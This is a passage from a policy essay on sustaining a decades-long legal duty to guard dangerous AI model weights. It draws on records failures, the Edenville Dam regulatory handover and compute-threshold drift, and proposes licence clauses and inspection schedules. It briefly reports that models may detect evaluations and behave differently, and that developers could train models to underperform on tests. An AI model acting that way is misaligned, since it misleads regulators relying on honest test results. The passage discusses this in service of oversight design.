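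FDA has since required departing scientists to hand over or destroy their dangerous samples, and it planned unannounced audits. It also searched every storage area, including those where it didn't expect to find anything dangerous. A search like this can find samples that inspectors would miss if they visited only the places on a list.

Bernard's panel wanted NIH to assign all research materials to individuals by name and update the assignments as staff changed. The example developer's licence names a post instead, so its file should also record who holds that post. An official can then see at once if the post is vacant.

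### A tracking system with missing controls

Records can also be incomplete in more ordinary cases than Goiânia and the smallpox vials. *Evaluation of Institutional Control Documentation in the Superfund Enterprise Management System* (2025), by EPA's independent inspector general, covered 70 Superfund sites that had received federal infrastructure money for new construction. Controls were in place at 29 of them, but the part of EPA's database meant for tracking controls was empty for 15 of those 29. It was also empty for 41 of the 52 sites with planned controls.

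EPA had just spent $26.5 million to upgrade the database. The upgrade made it easier to use, but the staff who transferred the old data did not fill in the gaps.

The problem had grown worse in 2014, when EPA combined five databases and left out a feature that let staff track controls EPA had planned but not yet put in place. EPA had added that feature to one of the databases in response to GAO's 2005 audit. In the combined system, staff can't normally enter a control until they have uploaded the legal document that creates it, so if nobody writes the document, nothing in the system shows that the control is missing. The standard report on controls lists only those that staff have entered, so it doesn't show the gap either.

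EPA's instructions had changed too. From 2010 to 2012, its manual required the data for planning and reporting, but in 2015 it stopped discussing the requirement. During the audit, staff in four of the ten regional offices said they never updated the entries. Some staff thought the system's reports would be useful if the data were complete, but they had little reason to fill in the gaps while the reports were useless.

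EPA accepted four of the five recommendations. It rejected the one to restore tracking of planned controls, saying that site managers had other planning documents and that oversight didn't depend on this database. This is a fair reply for any one site, because its manager can read the files and an empty entry doesn't prove that a control is missing. It is less convincing for the whole programme, because headquarters can't easily find out which sites need help when a single site can have hundreds of documents, and the planning documents EPA mentioned are optional.

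Accurate records aren't enough if nobody has to act on them. At a former wood-treatment plant in Florida, covenants prohibited residential and recreational use. Official reports had mentioned camping and trespassing there since at least March 2007, but in 2024 the inspector general found a large encampment of homeless people on the site.

Facilities that handle hazardous waste have similar problems. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Improve the Verification of Land-Use Controls* (2024) found no national process for tracking or verifying controls at such facilities where contamination remained. Borst (2024), in *Watchdog slams EPA over hazmat control oversight*, reported that some of the data were so illogical that nobody could tell from them whether a control was still in place. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported that inspections of large producers of hazardous waste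 were 20% below the required number between 2020 and 2024.

Physical warnings decay as well, and inspectors who only count signs can miss the problems. Eighteenmile Creek, a contaminated site in the same New York county as Love Canal, has one sign at its park to warn anglers about eating the fish. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Fish Consumption Advisory Signage at the Eighteenmile Creek Superfund Site* (2026) describes the sign as faded and says it doesn't list the affected species or how much of each is safe to eat. Thousands of anglers use the park, and in a 2008 survey 40% said they intended to eat their catch. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says the signs at a New Jersey site didn't meet the requirements of the official cleanup decision.

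### How monitoring corrected a forecast at Bikini

Monitoring can also show that the original plan was wrong. The 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll in the Pacific agreed to leave for what they understood would be a short time, and the United States then tested 23 nuclear weapons on or near the atoll. Islanders began to return in 1972. Officials told them to avoid locally grown food and limit how many coconuts they ate.

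The resettlement agreement required medical checks, which soon found rising levels of radioactive strontium and caesium in the islanders' bodies. By 1978 many people's doses were far above the highest forecast, and the islanders had to leave again. The National Research Council explains that the forecasters had relied on studies of continental soils. Bikini's soil is rich in calcium carbonate, and plants in such soil readily take up caesium in place of potassium. Coconut trees absorbed a lot of it, and coconuts were a much more important part of the local diet than officials had realised.

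The Council is right that the system of checks can be said to have worked, since it found the error and traced it to its source. But the warning came from the islanders' own bodies. Officials had made little effort to explain the risk to the islanders, yet expected them to control their own diet.

The checks succeeded because they measured the harm itself. An auditor who asked only whether officials had issued the dietary advice would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, the example developer's inspector should check that the company has a security policy and also test whether the security works. Nobody can reverse a leak of weights, so the test has to come before any harm. One option is to hire specialists to try to break in and reach a harmless file on the same machine as the weights.

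### Watching for known and unforeseen signs

Goble, Bier and Renn argue in *Two types of vigilance are essential to effective hazard management* that organisations need two kinds of attention. When people know what to look for, as the doctors at Bikini did, they can check warning signals and make sure that systems are working. When they don't, they have to notice anomalies, confusing signals and responsibilities that nobody has acknowledged. The FDA scientist found smallpox this way, by opening somebody else's boxes, which no procedure required.

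Checking for known signs and noticing surprises can interfere with each other, because checking requires focus and a strong framework of existing knowledge, while noticing a surprise requires people to look more widely and question that framework. An inspector with a 40-item checklist has little time to ask why a cupboard is locked. Goble and colleagues regard this conflict as a severe challenge for organisations. The simplest solution may be to have one inspector follow the checklist every year and another, who has not seen it, visit occasionally to look around and ask questions.

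Both kinds of vigilance tend to weaken when nothing happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that thieves will try to steal the weights. There is then an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without an attempt, so 20 quiet years are very weak evidence that the danger has gone. But by then managers will have approved 20 budgets that paid for guards, and seen no benefit from them. Cutting one inspection will probably do no visible harm, which makes it easier to cut the next.

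Inspectors get bored too. In laboratory experiments, people searching images miss a target more often when it rarely appears. Airports counter this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images screeners see. The same method would suit a containment duty. Somebody could hide a harmless drive, marked as a copy of Model M, in an ordinary storeroom and see whether the next search finds it. Such tests would give inspectors something to find and show the Regulator how often they miss it.

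### Record keeping for nuclear waste

Engineers design underground nuclear waste repositories to stay safe without human maintenance, but waste agencies still want later generations to know what is buried there so that nobody digs into it by accident. From 2011 to 2018, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a project on how to preserve that knowledge. Its final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), recommends starting this work while the people planning the site still have funding.

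The Nuclear Energy Agency describes 35 ways to preserve knowledge, including archives, surface markers, time capsules and local history societies. It advises waste agencies to combine them, using several media, holders and locations, so that a single fire or reorganisation can't destroy everything. Two of the methods, the key information file and the set of essential records, would suit an AI control particularly well. The file is a summary for people who know nothing about the site, and the set contains the more detailed documents that a later specialist would need.

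Records need regular checks even when copies are stored in several places. The National Research Council warned in 2000 that paper records easily get lost in archives and that electronic storage formats were changing in less than ten years. Suppose each holder independently has a 50% chance of losing its copy within 50 years. With four holders and no checks, the chance of losing every copy is about 6%. With only two holders, but a yearly check that replaces any missing copy, it falls to about 1%. A yearly test in which each holder has to find and open its copy therefore protects the records better than two extra copies that nobody checks.

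The copies also need to be fairly independent. If the Regulator and the company both keep their files with the same cloud provider, one closed account could remove both sets. A state archive is a useful place for another copy because its budget is separate from a federal regulator's and its staff's job is to preserve documents.

### How long AI laws require records to last

Current AI rules cover only a fraction of a 50-year duty.

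| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation on each general-purpose model | At least ten years |
| California's frontier AI law | The full text of any safety document published with parts removed | Five years |
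| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety plans and test results | Five years after the developer stops deploying the model |

These periods are sensible for products on sale, since a regulator mostly needs the records to investigate a recent accident. They work badly for a locked model. A developer that never sells or deploys the model may have no date from which to start counting. Even if the example developer's ten years began when its duty did, it could throw away the test results in 2037, when it would still have to guard the model for another 40 years. If a new manager then asked why the company was paying to protect the model, nobody would have the evidence to answer.

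The retention period should therefore depend on the duty. The example developer should keep its records until ten years after the duty ends, because a former duty-holder may still have to prove that it destroyed every copy.

### A schedule for the example developer

The summary should fit on two pages and make sense to someone who has never heard of the company. It should explain the danger, what nobody may do with the weights, who has to be told about a problem, and where the full file is. The file should contain the licence and its reasons, the test results, a list of every machine and copy, the inspection reports, and the names of the people who hold each post and key. It should also include instructions for reading the storage system and any software they require.

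All the keepers can hold the summary. Only the company, the Regulator and the Custodian should have the full file, because it contains the locations of the weights and the names of the key-holders, which would help a thief.

| Task | Who does it | How often | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm who holds each post and key | The company | Every three months, and whenever someone leaves | A vacant post or a missing key |
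| Count the copies on every listed machine | The inspector | Every year | A copy that has moved or disappeared |
| Find and open the records | Every holder, without warning | Every year | A lost or unreadable file |
| Rehearse a takeover | The Custodian, without warning | Every two years | A control that exists only on paper |
| Search places that aren't on the list | A different inspector | Every three years, and before any move or sale | A forgotten drive |
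| Copy the records to current formats | Every holder | Every five years | Files that only old software can open |

The takeover rehearsal is the best way to find a control that has stopped working, because it tests nearly every part of the system at once. The Regulator tells the Custodian to act as though the company had just closed. Using only the file, the Custodian has to find the right building, get in, identify the machine and decrypt a dummy file stored there. The dummy file should have its own pair of keys, held by the same people who hold the real ones, so that the rehearsal never exposes the weights. If the phone number no longer works or the new building manager has never heard of the arrangement, everyone finds out while the company still exists and can fix the problem.

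Some of these tasks carry risks of their own. Each visit lets another person near the weights, and each copy of the file could be stolen. A company could also become very good at rehearsals while neglecting the security they are supposed to test. The Regulator should therefore vary the tests and involve few people. But a yearly visit by one known inspector is a modest risk compared with leaving the room unvisited for 20 years.

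The licence could include three more terms:

> 17. The Company, the Regulator, the Custodian, the Trustee and the state archive must each keep a summary of this duty. The Company, the Regulator and the Custodian must also keep the full file. They must keep these records until ten years after the duty ends.
> 18. Once a year, on a date the holders don't know in advance, the inspector must ask each of them to produce its records within one working day. A holder that can't produce its records must replace them within 30 days.
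> 19. The Company must report every year on its copies of the weights and its training runs, even if it has nothing new to report. If its report or the inspector's doesn't reach the Regulator, the attorney general and the Trustee by the due date, the Trustee must pay for a new inspection within 30 days.

Clause 19 treats a missing report as a warning. In Goiânia, the regulator heard nothing and assumed that nothing had changed, and EPA's standard report did not show controls that staff had never entered. The Trustee is a good choice to watch for missing reports because it pays the inspector. If no invoice arrives one year, its accountants have a reason to ask why, even if they have never heard of Model M.

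## Preparing for the regulator to be closed, replaced or overruled

Under clause 19, a missing report alerts three offices, but most of the powers in the licence belong to one of them, the Regulator. Only the Regulator can consent to moving the weights, update the encryption standard or order the company to deliver every copy to the Custodian. By the earlier estimate, a regulatory agency has about an even chance of lasting 50 years, and it can stop protecting anyone long before it closes.

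### Four ways to lose oversight

| Event | What happens to the duty | What a drafter can arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the rule | It ends, even if the regulator and its staff remain | A second legal basis, such as a state law or a contract |
| Transfer to another body | It continues, but the new staff may lack records, skills or powers | A default holder that already has the file |
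| Change of mission | It stays in the rules, but officials give it less attention | A separate task that officials must report on every year |
| Loss of staff or budget | It stays in force, but nobody checks | Inspections that the trust fund pays for |

When a regulator is closed, replaced or overruled, one of the other two often follows. A government may transfer a regulator's duty to an office with a different mission and fewer staff, as happened with a dam in Michigan.

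### The Edenville Dam

Edenville Dam was one of four dams on connected lakes in central Michigan. A private company, Boyce Hydro, owned all four and sold their electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams, required Edenville to withstand the "probable maximum flood", an extreme flood that engineers calculate for each site. Engineers thought the spillways could pass about half of that flood. Enlarging them would have cost $5 million to $10 million, and Boyce said it couldn't afford the work.

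FERC revoked Edenville's licence on 10 September 2018, after 14 years of trying to make Boyce comply. According to the Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order on Liability* (2026), the commission said it had no other way to protect the public interest, and expected state agencies to have more authority over Boyce once the licence was revoked. Oversight passed to Michigan's environment department 15 days after the revocation.

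On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain, the lake rose about three feet above its previous record and part of the embankment collapsed within seconds. The water then destroyed the Sanford Dam downstream. Nobody died, but the flood caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Regulators told Boyce to hire an independent team to investigate. FERC reported that the company had not answered its demand for signed contracts by 13 July. Boyce filed for bankruptcy on 31 July, and FERC hired the investigators itself.

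#### What the handover lost

*Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) concluded that revoking the licence had made the dam less safe on balance. The revocation ended power generation at Edenville, which had earned about half of the four dams' revenue, so Boyce had even less money for repairs. It also stopped Boyce from releasing water through the powerhouse. Releasing water that way in May 2020 would have lowered the lake by up to 0.8 feet, which may or may not have saved the dam.

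The safety standard also fell. Michigan required a dam like Edenville to handle only half of the probable maximum flood, so a dam that had failed the federal test by a wide margin seemed at first to pass the state one, even though the flood risk had not changed.

The new regulator also began without most of the records. Michigan asked FERC for its inspection reports three days after the revocation, but did not have them until January 2019, nearly four months later. In the meantime, two state engineers visited the dam and got part of one report from the owner. Only in early 2020 did the state conclude that the dam failed even the lower standard. Its dam safety unit had a supervisor and two other engineers for roughly 1,000 dams.

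A local body, the Four Lakes Task Force, was arranging to buy the dams and pay for the upgrade. But FERC's policy was to talk only to the licence-holder, so the task force couldn't argue for keeping the licence. France and colleagues think, with hindsight, that FERC should have kept the licence in force and worked with both the owner and the buyer.

Oversight improved in some ways under the state. Michigan did talk to the task force, and it could order the removal of an unsafe dam, which FERC could do only in an emergency. But Michigan was also responsible for the lake's wildlife. When Boyce lowered the lake without permission, state biologists estimated the damage to mussels at more than $300 million. Flood victims later argued that the state had put mussels before people. The court rejected this argument, and the investigators found that a lower lake alone would very probably not have prevented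 the collapse.

The collapse can't be blamed on the handover. Builders in the 1920s had left loose sand in a steep embankment, and nobody had ever analysed the stability of the section that failed. FERC's files were wrong on this point, so even a perfect transfer would have passed the mistake to Michigan. The investigators also doubted that a better-staffed state programme would have found the mistake. In April 2026 the court ruled that the state wasn't liable and had acted promptly. That ruling is weak evidence that the handover went well, because the flood victims had to prove an abuse of power, not just that the state was slow to start.

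The example developer's licence has the same weakness as Boyce's, because the developer's containment duty is a condition of its permission to train. If the Regulator revoked that permission as a punishment, the company would lose income, but its duty to guard Model M might also end. The Regulator should be able to stop the training as a penalty without ending the duty to guard the model.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

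On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created the first American reporting requirement for large AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for one trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

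In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty after less than 15 months. Three days later he signed another order that told officials to review everything done under the old one and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The White House said Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in AI.

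Some of the work survived, including the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on the government's own use of AI, but the new guidance kept a chief AI officer in each agency and still required checks on high-impact uses. The compulsory reports had no such replacement. California's frontier AI law restored a narrower version in January 2026, when it began requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

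For almost a year, then, a company could have moved a dangerous model's weights to a less secure building without having to report it to any American official under these rules. The order may still have been the right choice, since a president can act in weeks when Congress might take years. But a duty that a president creates alone can end just as quickly, so a drafter who begins with an order needs a plan for replacing it with a statute.

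By December 2026 the Trump administration was in practice approving advanced AI models before release, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a White House group called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The MONITOR Act would put the approvals into law. Until Congress passes it or a similar bill, the next president could end them.

### Two institutes with new names

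Britain's institute has had four names since it began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute later that year, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the last change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also created a criminal misuse team with the interior ministry and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

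In June 2025, the American institute became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's remit included testing for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, assessing foreign models, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Earlier that year, new instructions to the institute's research partners had left out AI safety and fairness.

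Much of the technical work continued under both new names. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described security testing they had done with the two institutes. Britain's institute also kept studying whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and started a fund for alignment research. The shift towards security might have been an improvement for someone worried about stolen weights, but it was a loss for anyone relying on the institutes to study bias.

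Whether the old institutes ended depends on the definition. Under Lewis's test, which requires name, location and functions to change together, neither did. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, write that some researchers count even a new name as a kind of termination, because it is a political act, while others count an organisation as ended only when it no longer exists in any form. These definitions don't help the example developer's inspector much. After any reorganisation, someone has to check who now does each of the old regulator's tasks.

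A regulator's loss of staff is harder to see from outside than a change of name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed rule requiring models to pass an assessment before release would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had enough staff to check two models a year and developers released ten, most would go unchecked even though the law had not changed.

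### Which designs help an agency last

Lewis found that American agencies survived longer when their founders had insulated them from the president. The insulated agencies stood outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, and limited how many appointees could come from one party. Agencies created by statute also outlasted those created by presidential or departmental order.

In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010), Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen tested these findings on 63 agencies that the US government created between 1933 and 1936. Sixteen of them still existed in 2007. Because all 63 began under Franklin Roosevelt during the Great Depression, the effects of differences in their design should be easier to isolate.

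They found that some features were linked to a higher risk of closure in an agency's early years and a lower risk later. An agency run by a board or commission was more likely to close than one with a single head for about the first six and a half years, and less likely after that. Independence from other agencies followed the same pattern, but the change came at about five and a half years. One possible explanation, which can't be confirmed from the data, is that a young agency outside any department has no minister to defend it. The finding on distance from the president is shaky, because one measure showed higher risk early and lower risk later, while another showed the opposite.

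The evidence on statutes is mixed too. Agencies created by law lasted 37 years on average and the rest 23, while the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted less than nine. But neither kind of origin had a statistically significant effect once Boin and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, though a study of only 63 agencies could easily miss a real effect. The later review by Kuipers and colleagues lists a firm basis in legislation and a regulatory role among the features that consistently help agencies survive, but not boards or distance from a ministry.

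Governments also close agencies that their own party created. Of the New Deal agencies that were abolished, 83% ended while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress. Many had finished their work or had disappointed Democrats.

Boin and colleagues also question whether an agency that politicians can't close is desirable. Without the threat of closure, its staff have less reason to adapt or perform well, and voters lose some control over their government. They recommend designing agencies to adapt. This seems right for AI, where a regulator that never changes would soon be checking the wrong things. It also means that a duty lasting 50 years shouldn't depend on making one agency permanent.

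Fixed terms protect regulators only if courts enforce them, and this legal insulation may be weaker now than in the period Lewis studied. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump's dismissals of two members of independent boards stand while their lawsuits continued.

### The pending US bills and the EU's AI Act

None of the three main American proposals is law. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act are bills, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The EU's AI Act is in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

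| Feature | The three US proposals | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in legislation | Yes, if Congress passes one | Yes |
| Insulation from the executive | Little, because the regulator would be in the Commerce Department | Little, because the Commission is the EU's executive |
| Leadership | The June 2026 draft behind FRONTIER had a single director | 27 commissioners, who decide collectively |
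| Backup if the regulator stops work | Stronger state laws would remain | No other regulator has the same powers over these models |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft under which CAISI would have had a single director, appointed by the commerce secretary. The SAFE AI Act gives the secretary the power to block a dangerous release. A single official can act quickly in an emergency, but a president who disagrees has only one person to persuade or replace. If agencies behave as they did in the New Deal, putting the regulator in a department might still help it survive its first few years.

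Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in April 2027, those measures would begin in October 2028, a month before a presidential election. A new president could then inherit a regulator with hardly any record to defend.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. Companies reasonably object to answering to several regulators with different forms and deadlines. But if federal law cancels the state rules and a later government neglects the federal ones, no one will enforce either. State rules may also be weaker than federal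 ones, as they were at Edenville.

The EU's AI Act handles reorganisation well. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work, but the Act defines that office as a function of the Commission and treats every mention of it as a mention of the Commission. If the office were renamed or closed, the Commission could still demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can't repeal these powers alone, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree.

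The Act does more to protect the Commission's enforcement powers than to ensure they are used. The Commission decides how many people work on enforcement, and because it has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, no national regulator can step in if it does too little. The Act also mostly excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so these powers may not cover a model that its developer keeps in-house and never sells.

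### A handover checklist

Clause 7 lets the remaining enforcers choose a replacement if the Regulator disappears, but they have 60 days to do it and may disagree. The licence should name a default regulator from the start, and that regulator should answer to a different government so that one election can't remove both regulators. California's Office of Emergency Services is a possible choice, since it already receives reports of serious AI incidents.

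The federal government can't order a state agency to run a federal programme, so the state has to agree beforehand, and its legislature may need to give the agency the necessary powers. The agency also needs money to keep someone trained. A retainer of $500,000 a year would increase the amount needed in the trust fund by about $20 million, assuming a 1% return.

| Step in the handover | When | What it prevents |
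|---|---|---|
| Give the default regulator the full file and update it | Every year, before anyone plans a transfer | The wait of nearly four months for Edenville's records |
| List every task and name the person who will do it | Before the transfer | A task that disappears under a new name or mission |
| Visit every listed machine together | Before the transfer | A new regulator that knows the site only on paper |
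| Compare the two regulators' standards | Before the transfer | A danger that seems to shrink because the test is easier |
| Work out what the change will cost the company | Before the transfer | A penalty that removes the money for safety |
| Meet the inspector, Trustee, Custodian and any likely buyer | Within 30 days | A regulator that talks only to the current licence-holder |
| List open violations and questions that nobody has studied | Within 30 days | Trust in an old conclusion that no one tested |
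| Have an outside expert recheck the main assumptions | Within a year | An inherited mistake like the one about the embankment |

An extra copy of the full file gives thieves another target, so the default regulator could keep its copy encrypted and open it only for the yearly test, the rehearsals and a real transfer.

Three more terms would give the checklist legal force:

> 20. The Default Regulator named in the register takes over the Regulator's powers over this duty if the Regulator closes or loses those powers. It also takes them over if the Regulator misses a required inspection and does not carry it out within 90 days of a written warning from the Trustee.
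> 21. If the Regulator suspends or revokes the Company's permission to train, the Company must still guard the weights, report on them and pay for both.
> 22. In a planned transfer, the old Regulator keeps its powers until the new one confirms in writing that it has finished every step due before the transfer. The stricter of their two standards applies until the new Regulator publishes its reasons for changing that standard.

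Clause 20 covers a regulator that still exists but has run out of inspectors. The Trustee gives the warning because it already watches for missing reports under clause 19. The 90 days keep the Regulator from losing its powers over an ordinary delay, such as a busy month.

None of these terms can stop a legislature from repealing the law behind the licence. The company should also promise the Trustee and the Custodian, in a contract under state law, that it will keep guarding the weights. That contract would survive the repeal of a federal licensing rule unless Congress overrode it too, and the money would stay in the trust. The contractual duty would be weaker than the licensing one, since a bankruptcy court could let the company reject the contract, but the inspector would still have someone to report to.

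The regulators should also rehearse the transfer. In 2019 the counties around Edenville practised their emergency plan for a dam failure. When the lake rose the following May, Midland County's emergency manager distrusted the reports from the dam and ordered an evacuation the night before the dam collapsed. The written plan could be read as allowing the manager to wait until the dam failed. Local officials partly credited the exercise for how smoothly the evacuation went.

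## Keeping the rule effective as AI technology changes

A regulator that has rehearsed its handover can still end up enforcing a rule that no longer covers anything dangerous, even if nobody repeals the rule or cuts the inspectors' budget.

### Policy drift and practical drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this problem policy drift in a 2004 article on American social policy. A rule drifts when it loses its effect because the world changes while its text doesn't. For example, the US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still there in 2025. Prices had risen by about half in that time, so the wage bought about a third less, even though no legislator had voted to cut it.

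Repeal removes the text, as when President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order. Reinterpretation, which Hacker calls conversion, leaves the text in place while officials use it differently. For example, a regulator might decide that computation used to generate training data doesn't count towards a threshold. A company or campaign group can find that decision and challenge it. Drift is harder to challenge because there may be no decision to object to. Hacker also argued that drift is often deliberate, since people who dislike a rule may find it easier to block updates than to win a vote on repeal. An AI developer that couldn't get the licensing law repealed might only have to delay its next revision.

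Daily practice can also move away from a written procedure. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, called this practical drift in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*, which examines an accident in April 1994. Two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Under the written rules, fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered. But the helicopters routinely went in earlier, and their crews used a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. Over three fairly quiet years, each unit had adapted the rules to its own work while assuming that the others still followed them.

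An inspector can find practical drift by watching whether staff follow the procedure. This won't reveal policy drift, because a company can follow an obsolete rule perfectly. To find policy drift, somebody also has to check whether the rule still addresses the danger.

### A threshold fixed in training compute

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. If a developer in 2026 needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that can break into power plant control systems, that training run is ten times the threshold and requires a licence.

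If the compute needed for the same ability starts at 10²⁷ and falls threefold a year, it will be 10²⁷ / 3^*t* after *t* years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold fall each year. The table shows the compute the power-plant model would need at each of these rates.

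| Compute needed | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Falls below 10²⁶ FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.9 years |
| Falls threefold a year | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 2 × 10²³ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹² | 1.4 years |

The threshold stops working within four years at any of these rates. The 20-year figures are much less useful because they differ by a factor of about two billion and the lower ones are hard to believe. A single H100 chip could train the model in about ten minutes on the threefold trend, and in less than a hundredth of a second on the fastest trend. The trend has to slow down at some point, but nobody knows when.

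The rate has also changed recently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving at about double its earlier pace by October 2026. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from a 30% speedup to a tripling. If the compute requirement began to fall ninefold a year, which is twice the rate on a logarithmic scale, the threshold would fail after about one year. A halt on frontier training would probably slow the trend, because researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from.

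A rule that uses training compute to identify dangerous models can miss some of them even before algorithms improve. Most of the computation used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was also trained through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These models also do better when they use more computation for reasoning, and that computation happens after training.

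*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that legislators were relying on larger pretraining runs to produce more capable models just as that approach might be reaching its limits. The warning was right about the next few months, but pretraining then recovered. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. A law written around either trend would have needed revision within about three years.

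The definition of training compute also allows practical drift. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. An engineer filling in the example developer's yearly report might leave both out because the form has no box for them. Her successors would copy the method, and after ten years the company could be reporting half the compute the drafter meant to count, even though no one had lied.

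### Four ways to update the threshold

| Repair | What it costs | How companies can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold on a schedule | More and more harmless projects need a licence | Split a run in two, or leave some computation out |
| Measure capability | Developers must build the model, or part of it, before anyone can test it | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Regulate the largest developers | Small companies with dangerous models escape | Move the work to a partner or a new company |
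| Let an agency revise the rule | The agency needs staff who understand the newest models | Supply the evidence and experts that the agency relies on |

A schedule doesn't need anyone to act, which is valuable over 50 years. But a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold each year reaches 10²² FLOP after 8.4 years. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computation in two weeks, so universities and small companies would then need licences for ordinary work. The schedule could also be wrong. If the compute needed to build the power-plant model halved only every 14 months, the threshold after those 8.4 years would be almost 700 times lower than the amount needed.

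Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, but regulators must decide whether to license training before there is a finished model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that people are least able to judge a model's dangerous properties while it is still in training. Test results can also be misleading. Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Even an honest developer might therefore submit a result that makes its model look safer than it is.

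Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate large companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research. They count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Governments already supervise banks and insurers this way because those companies' products change too quickly for rules about each one. With this approach, the regulator can also ask about a new training method before anyone has defined it.

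That is probably the best starting point for a licensing duty, but falling costs will weaken it too. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the compute it requires falls threefold a year, the same run will cost about $4 million after five years, even if chips don't get any cheaper. A company well below the spending limit could then afford it. Like Friedman's formula for shared liability, the rule would also not cover a company that had stopped training but still held a dangerous model.

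The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can change that figure without new legislation. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Agencies can keep a technical limit current for years. From 1996 to 2002, the US government raised the speed at which computers needed an export licence for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, from 7 billion operations a second to 190 billion. Ordinary computers were getting faster, so the old limit would have covered machines of little military interest. Exporters wanted those increases, but an AI regulator would often have to lower its threshold, against the wishes of the companies that know most about the technology.

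### The dispute over perplexity

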